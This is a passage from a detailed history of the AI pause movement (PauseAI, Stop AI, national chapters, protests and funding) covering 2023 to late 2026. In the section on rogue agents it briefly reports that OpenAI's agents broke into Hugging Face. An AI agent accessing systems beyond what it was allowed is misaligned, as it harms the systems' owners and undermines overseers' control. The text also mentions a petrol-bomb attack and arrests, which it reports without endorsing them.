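The two asked for the same thing, an indefinite pause under an international treaty. Elmore put particular effort into arguing against delaying the pause. Scott Alexander had popularised the idea of a "surgical pause", in which companies keep developing AI until just before it becomes dangerous and then stop, so that researchers have the best possible models to study. Elmore compared this to braking right before a cliff without knowing where the edge is. She argued that anybody who knew when AI would become dangerous would already have solved much of the problem. When Alexander sorted the debaters into camps, she asked him to list her under "stop".

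Some AI safety organisations told Elmore privately that campaigning would be easier after a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten the public. She agreed, but said that movements that seem spontaneous usually have organisers and networks already in place, and that the first accident might be too severe to leave any chance to campaign afterwards.

She wanted the United States to pause even if China did not. She said that refusing to stop because a rival continues amounts to trying "to die earlier". Her argument holds if advanced AI is likely to kill everyone whoever builds it, but it does not address the view that an American company would be more careful than a Chinese one, or that Chinese power is a greater danger than AI.

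### Stop AI

Kirchner was only briefly an ally of PauseAI US. After the dispute over civil disobedience, he founded Stop AI with Guido Reichstadter and, according to Stop AI (2025), a third co-founder, Derek Allen. PauseAI US has since said that the actions its leaders refused to allow included protesters chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and obstructing people leaving.

Stop AI then used tactics that PauseAI had forbidden. WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* reported that in February 2025 police arrested protesters for locking the front doors of OpenAI's office in the Mission Bay district. FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported that, before one protest, the group announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors. The group demanded that the government close OpenAI and ban AGI permanently. One protester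 said that OpenAI had no proof that a system smarter than people would stay safe forever, and should never build one without such proof.

Like Stop AI, PauseAI wants developers to prove that a system is safe, but Stop AI does not expect anyone ever to do so. The two groups differ more in their tactics than in their aims. PauseAI US tells the authorities and the building's security staff about its protests in advance. Volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law, as PauseAI's code of conduct also requires. Organisers turn away signs that show blood or could otherwise suggest violence, and one volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement.

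In a 2024 Stop AI press release, an organiser said that PauseAI might seem radical to people in technology but not to the general public, and that a complete stop was no more radical. PauseAI US says that Stop AI is "a completely separate organization" and that it has never worked with the group.

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI. A member of the company's security team later said there was no sign of an active threat. Stop AI said it had expelled a member that week, accusing him of assaulting a colleague and renouncing nonviolence. It had warned the police and the AI companies, but knew of no specific threat. PauseAI US condemned violence and explained how the two groups had separated, acknowledging its joint protest with No AGI in 2024. It needed to explain this partly because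 outsiders tend to group the organisations together. WIRED, for example, listed Stop AI, No AGI and PauseAI side by side as protesters at AI companies' offices.

### PauseAI US to late 2026

In 2025 PauseAI US opposed a clause in a budget bill before Congress that would have stopped states from regulating AI. That May, PauseAI US (2025) asked supporters to urge their senators to invoke the Byrd Rule, which allows senators to strike provisions unrelated to the budget from a budget bill. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Many other groups had opposed it, so nobody can say how much the calls from PauseAI's supporters mattered. The vote preserved states' existing powers but did not slow any company down. The organisation later described its work as media, volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying. Protesting was one of its two main activities in 2024, but it now treats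 protests as one way of reaching the public, along with the press and ordinary conversation.

Elmore remained executive director, but she had fallen out with much of the community she came from. When Joseph Carlsmith, whose paper on power-seeking AI the open letter cites, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she called him a "sellout". In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* she wrote that working for a pause had cost her "a community I loved". By then more groups were protesting too. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that on 20 October 2026 activists rallied for a freeze on AI development in 50 American cities and on college campuses. Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched that August, organised the rallies. An organiser from another group, Stop the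 AI Race, also spoke in San Francisco, where about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI, roughly as many as had joined Elmore's protest outside Meta three years earlier.

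## National chapters and the movement by late 2026

On Monday 13 May 2024, a week before governments met in Seoul for the second AI summit, PauseAI volunteers protested in a dozen or so countries. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) counted thirteen, including the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. PauseAI's post the next day, which appears in ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024), claimed "14 cities. 12 countries." PauseAI's short history also gives thirteen and lists the same six countries in the same order as TIME, so its writer probably used the article. Twelve may be the better figure, since the organisers posted it after the event. Both figures are higher than that for the October 2023 protest, which took place in eight countries at most.

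The crowds had not grown. In London, roughly 20 people chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, about as many as Meindertsma remembered at the largest protest of 2023. According to TIME, the protesters wanted governments to freeze new frontier models until companies let outsiders test them thoroughly. PauseAI's written proposal was stricter, requiring a guarantee of safety. Tara Steele, a freelance writer who had lost work since ChatGPT came out, said she was protesting mainly because she feared later models. Another protester, Anthony Bailey, later led PauseAI's software team. Garrison Lovely, who watched the New York protest outside Microsoft, wrote that most passers-by ignored it and that the most common objection was that disaster was inevitable.

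PauseAI says its protests before the Paris summit of February 2025 were even larger, and that volunteers in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo joined for the first time.

### Becoming a chapter

According to *national groups*, PauseAI's guide for founders, someone starting a national chapter first describes their plan in a project channel on the Discord server. They then contact PauseAI Global, which can offer money, materials and coaching. In practice, a chapter is recognised when PauseAI gives it an official email address and adds it to the list of chapters on the website. For the chapter's own web presence, the founder can use a page on PauseAI's site, as the Australians did, copy and translate the whole site, or build a separate one, as the French did.

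PauseAI Global describes itself as a federation whose groups share a mission, values and message but have "significant local autonomy". However, an executive team of three paid directors sets the strategy, allocates the money and chooses campaign themes after consulting chapter leaders. Chapters adapt the themes to their own countries. An invited council of experienced volunteers advises the directors. Its members may argue against a plan until the directors decide, but must then accept the decision.

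PauseAI Global pays the directors of the chapters it considers most important, so a paid director who objects to the strategy is objecting to an employer. Other chapter leaders are volunteers or work for their own chapter. In an earlier version of the same page, national groups were "responsible for national-level strategy", whereas in the newer one they adapt a global strategy. Chapters seem to have lost some formal independence as PauseAI hired staff.

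The national chapters still largely chose their own activities. In 2025 and 2026 the British chapter campaigned over a broken promise by Google, the German chapter collected the signatures of 150 professors, and the French chapter planned a march between two embassies. All worked from the same public statement, which asks for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems. In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from the statement because some supporters thought it implied that the pause would be short. More than 700 people had signed the statement by then.

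PauseAI US never fitted this arrangement, since it ran and funded itself. In 2026, PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, objecting to attacks on people's character, according to comments on the LessWrong post *pauseai has officially disendorsed pauseai us*.

PauseAI claimed chapters in 13 countries in September 2025 and said in February 2026 that it was active in more than 14. Shaastra's *pause you leap*, an article in an Indian university magazine, gives 15, and a newspaper report from October 2026 gives 17. The counts may not use the same definition, but the increase is modest and believable. In early 2026 PauseAI named leaders for 13 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Serbia and Canada, but none for the Netherlands, although Meindertsma, Barten and van den Ingh still made up the board of PauseAI Global. The Dutch volunteers may not have needed a separate chapter,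 because the international body had grown out of their group.

### The British chapter

The British chapter began with a table that Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller set up outside DeepMind in May 2023. By spring 2025 Miller was running it largely by himself, and its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. He later suspended his doctorate at Oxford to lead the chapter.

On 30 June 2025 the chapter returned to DeepMind's London office to protest over Google's safety promises. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul the year before, agreeing to test its models rigorously and be open about the testing, including any government involvement. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on its safety tests. A month later it published a short document that described some internal tests but none by outsiders. PauseAI wrote that Google would not answer when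 *Fortune* asked whether governments had been involved.

The protesters wanted Google to define "deployment" as the moment the public can use a model, set a timetable for its safety reports, and say which outside bodies had tested each model and when. The definition mattered because companies often release a model first as a preview or an experiment, and can then argue that the report is not yet due. PauseAI acknowledged that the models of 2025 could not cause mass destruction, but argued that a company that broke small promises would also break larger ones.

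PauseAI called this its biggest protest yet but did not say how many people came. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* later put attendance at "just a few dozen". Some of the protesters had probably travelled to London for PauseAI's first training conference, held that month.

The chapter then turned the complaint into an open letter to Demis Hassabis. Members emailed their MPs and asked them to sign. When *Time* published the story on 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from more than ten parties had signed, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on digital rights. The chapter later put the total at 63. Google told *Time* that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, only after releasing it on 25 March.

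A few months later Google gave the institute access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, a newsletter from around the start of December, said the company had "mostly stuck to" its commitments this time. The chapter suggests that its letter helped. This is more plausible than the idea that the May 2023 protests led to the Bletchley summit, because the letter was about this kind of testing and Google had to answer a reporter's questions about it. But journalists and safety researchers had also criticised Google, and the company had given no reason for the change that would settle whether the letter helped.

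In October 2025, the chapter screened a documentary in Parliament about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. That December it helped organise a debate in Westminster Hall, a side chamber where members of Parliament discuss a subject without a binding vote. The chapter sent every member a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Several signatories of the letter took part in the debate.

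By spring 2026 the chapter was working on a cybersecurity bill, hoping to create a way to report new kinds of AI-assisted attack to the institute. It was also calling for a law on developers' liability. These requests were much smaller than a pause, so politicians could support them immediately, and they gave volunteers a reason to meet politicians. The government had offered less than the chapter wanted, and at the February march Miller complained that there had been "no new legislation, not even a consultation".

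The British chapter cost about £100,000 a year, and PauseAI Global had paid for all of it. Under the federal model, chapters became separate legal bodies that had to raise their own money. The British chapter had funding only until the end of June 2026, and shortly before then it had raised about £5,000. It was still organising protests that November.

### PauseCon in London and Brussels

The British chapter ran the first PauseCon, PauseAI Global's training conference, in London in June 2025. Volunteers from several countries attended workshops on organising and campaigning, and heard speakers including Rob Miles, who had joined Elmore's protest at Meta, and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns for limits on the technology. PauseAI reported over 50 attendees, and the British chapter reported around 60.

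The German volunteers went home and organised the professors' petition. Another participant, Didier Coeurnelle, offered to start and fund a second conference in Brussels. PauseAI announced it for 11 to 13 December 2025, then moved it to 21 to 23 February 2026. After two days of training, the volunteers held a public meeting in the European Parliament, where Brando Benifei argued that the code of practice under the EU's AI law could be extended to systems that companies use only internally. If he is right, regulators could regulate a model before its release, which is when PauseAI thinks rules matter most. PauseAI also called a demonstration outside the building on 23 February to ask the EU to open negotiations on a treaty.

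The conferences also helped to fill protests. The British organisers found it much easier to get people to register for a talk than for a demonstration, so they held the two close together and invited everyone who registered for the talk to the demonstration. The DeepMind protest of June 2025 followed this pattern, and the London march of February 2026 took place five days after the Brussels meeting ended.

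### From Meindertsma to Fournes

In autumn 2025 Meindertsma handed leadership of PauseAI Global to Maxime Fournes, the director of the French chapter. The exact date is uncertain, but a copy of PauseAI's staff page from 25 November lists Fournes as chief executive, and the newsletter announcing his appointment came out before the Amsterdam protest of 13 December.

Fournes had been a machine-learning engineer. He became worried after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, took a sabbatical and joined PauseAI in November 2023. PauseAI emphasised his record in France, where the chapter had grown quickly, its protests had led to about 30 press articles, and he had become a regular guest on television and podcasts. Clémence Peyrot, who had managed campaigns for an animal advocacy group, replaced him in France. Fournes said the people trying to stop the race to build a "God-like entity" had to make their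 coordination grow exponentially.

PauseAI did not explain why Meindertsma stepped back, and did not mention him in the announcement. Money was probably part of the reason, because the group had less need to rely on a founder with another job once it could pay a full-time leader. In September the Future of Life Institute awarded PauseAI a grant, and the group advertised four paid posts, including leaders for the French and British chapters. Until then, Meindertsma had led the international body while running his own company, an arrangement that Elmore had criticised the year before.

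Meindertsma remained chairman of the board, which approves the strategy, the annual budget and any major change to the structure but stays out of daily decisions.

### Amsterdam and ASML

PauseAI returned to the Netherlands, where it began, for a protest in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025. It chose the country because of the Dutch company ASML, the only one that can make the most advanced chip-printing machines. PauseAI asked the government to let ASML supply only customers that committed to a moratorium on superintelligence in a binding agreement, accepted checks by an independent commission, and required the same of their own business customers.

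The last condition matters most because ASML sells its machines to manufacturers such as TSMC, not to AI companies. These manufacturers make chips for designers such as Nvidia, whose customers include the companies that train frontier models. A promise by TSMC not to build a superintelligence would achieve nothing, since it has no plans to build one. But if each buyer had to pass the condition on, it would eventually reach OpenAI or Google. TSMC would find it hard to refuse because it has nowhere else to buy the machines.

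PauseAI pointed out that ASML already withholds machines from China and Russia on national security grounds, which shows that the Dutch state can control who gets them. But the United States had pressed for the restrictions on China, while PauseAI's conditions would mainly affect American companies, so the Dutch government would be acting against its most powerful ally. It would also have to decide on its own what the moratorium covered, since no treaty defined one. The proposal is unrealistic as a law for a single country to pass. It makes more sense as a demonstration that a treaty could be enforced, and PauseAI gave this as one of its reasons for seeking press coverage.

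Around 25 people came. The location had little connection to the message, since ASML's headquarters are in Veldhoven, more than 100 kilometres from Amsterdam, and the government sits in The Hague.

### The London marches of 2026

Eleven weeks later, on 28 February, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. This is one of the movement's few turnout figures that an outside source supports. Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak and reported that Pull the Plug, a new group that organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day, including people at a discussion afterwards.

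Pull the Plug campaigns mainly against the harms AI already causes, and wants citizens' assemblies with legal powers to decide how it develops. Frieda Lurken, one of its founders, also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The march brought together the two camps that had quarrelled over the open letter in 2023, and Lurken said that concerns about the present and the future "don't have to be played out against each other". According to the British chapter, the two groups were present in equal numbers, but a politician could not have told from the crowd how many marchers wanted a pause.

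PauseAI's press release was again careless about expert opinion. It quoted Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of human extinction at between 10 and 50 per cent if companies build a superintelligence. AI Impacts' October 2023 survey gives little support for "most", unless Russell meant a narrower group of experts.

According to the British chapter, attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. The London figures roughly fit this if only PauseAI's half of the February 2026 march is counted, with attendance rising from about 20 people in May 2024 to about 150. Counting all 300 marchers gives a doubling time of about five and a half months, but part of that growth came from an ally's supporters. Both estimates depend on a handful of events.

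| Date | Protest | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Government department, London | 20 or so | TIME |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 13 December 2025 | Amsterdam | Around 25 | PauseAI |
| 28 February 2026 | March, London | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| November 2026 | March, London | "Hundreds" | Yeni Şafak |

The chapter imagines a future march of a million people in Westminster, set off by an AI disaster short of extinction. If attendance doubled every seven months, it would take until the end of 2032 to grow from 300 to a million. Many of the movement's members expect superintelligence before then, so the plan depends on the disaster rather than on steady growth.

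The chapter had also hoped to hold a protest by the autumn at least twice as large as the February march. A Turkish newspaper, Yeni Şafak, reported only that "hundreds" marched in London on a weekend in November to demand a pause. At the chapter's rate of growth, about 700 people would have come. That number is consistent with "hundreds", but so is a march no larger than February's.

### Rogue agents and a resignation

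There is better evidence that more people volunteered. Sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, nearly fourteen times the rate before the summer. The *Guardian* reported these figures in October 2026. The Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted the article, and Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian report, credits the newspaper.

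Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic, working on the first stage of training, in which models learn from huge amounts of data. He announced his resignation on 8 September, writing that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. It already had a website, an onboarding team and local groups for people who wanted to get involved. Elmore had argued that such a network should be built before the first serious accident.

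The sign-up figures came from PauseAI, and filling in a form takes little effort. Nobody seems to have reported how many of the newcomers stayed. Fournes said many existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give the cause much more of their time, which may have helped more than the sign-ups. Miller found it easier than ever to hand out leaflets outside Brixton station, because somebody stopped to talk every few minutes. They mostly worried about schools and sloppy office work, though younger people spoke more often of AI "killing everyone".

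Public concern was much wider than the movement. In a poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September, described in Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, 48 per cent of 2,094 French adults wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models, and 33 per cent wanted it to continue. The poll took place within a week of Coxon's resignation, when the warnings were in the news and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had just spoken in favour of slowing down. On 21 September PauseAI's activists were back outside the European Parliament, repeating the warnings from Anthropic.

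### Arguments over direct action

As the movement against AI grew, more people became willing to break the rules PauseAI sets for its own protests. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi, the director of the SB 1047 documentary, did the same outside DeepMind. Denys Sheremet flew from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. PauseAI said it had no part in the strikes but had "a huge amount of respect" for the strikers. This was consistent with its rules, since a hunger strike is peaceful and legal.

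Fournes opposed disruptive protest more firmly in 2026. In August a court jailed Wynd Kaufmyn for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, and in October members of Pull the Plug, PauseAI's partner in the February march, interrupted an industry dinner in London where an Nvidia executive was speaking. Fournes told the *Guardian* that such direct action was "extremely counterproductive" because AI companies could present the whole movement as criminal. That risk had grown since April, when somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. But PauseAI's lawful pickets had seldom got as much attention as one Pull the Plug member's outburst at a conference in September, which received 153,000 likes on Instagram and a mention in the *Washington Post*.

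### November 2026

The French chapter planned its largest march for 14 November with Stop the AI Race, the campaign whose organiser had spoken outside OpenAI in October. According to Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, the march would go from the American embassy to the Chinese one and on to the Trocadéro, four days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen. The organisers also announced protests for the same day in Washington, New York, San Francisco, Boston, Montreal and Toronto. The Paris route suited PauseAI's argument better than most of its earlier protest locations, since the group had always said a pause depended on the American and Chinese governments.

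Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading. They demanded a ban on AI that develops further AI. AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reported that investors valued Anthropic at about $1.27 trillion by the end of the day, and that Coxon spoke to the protesters. He told the agency that the problem was now political rather than technical, and that only political action would slow the companies down. He had promised the proceeds of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, but had not yet said which ones.
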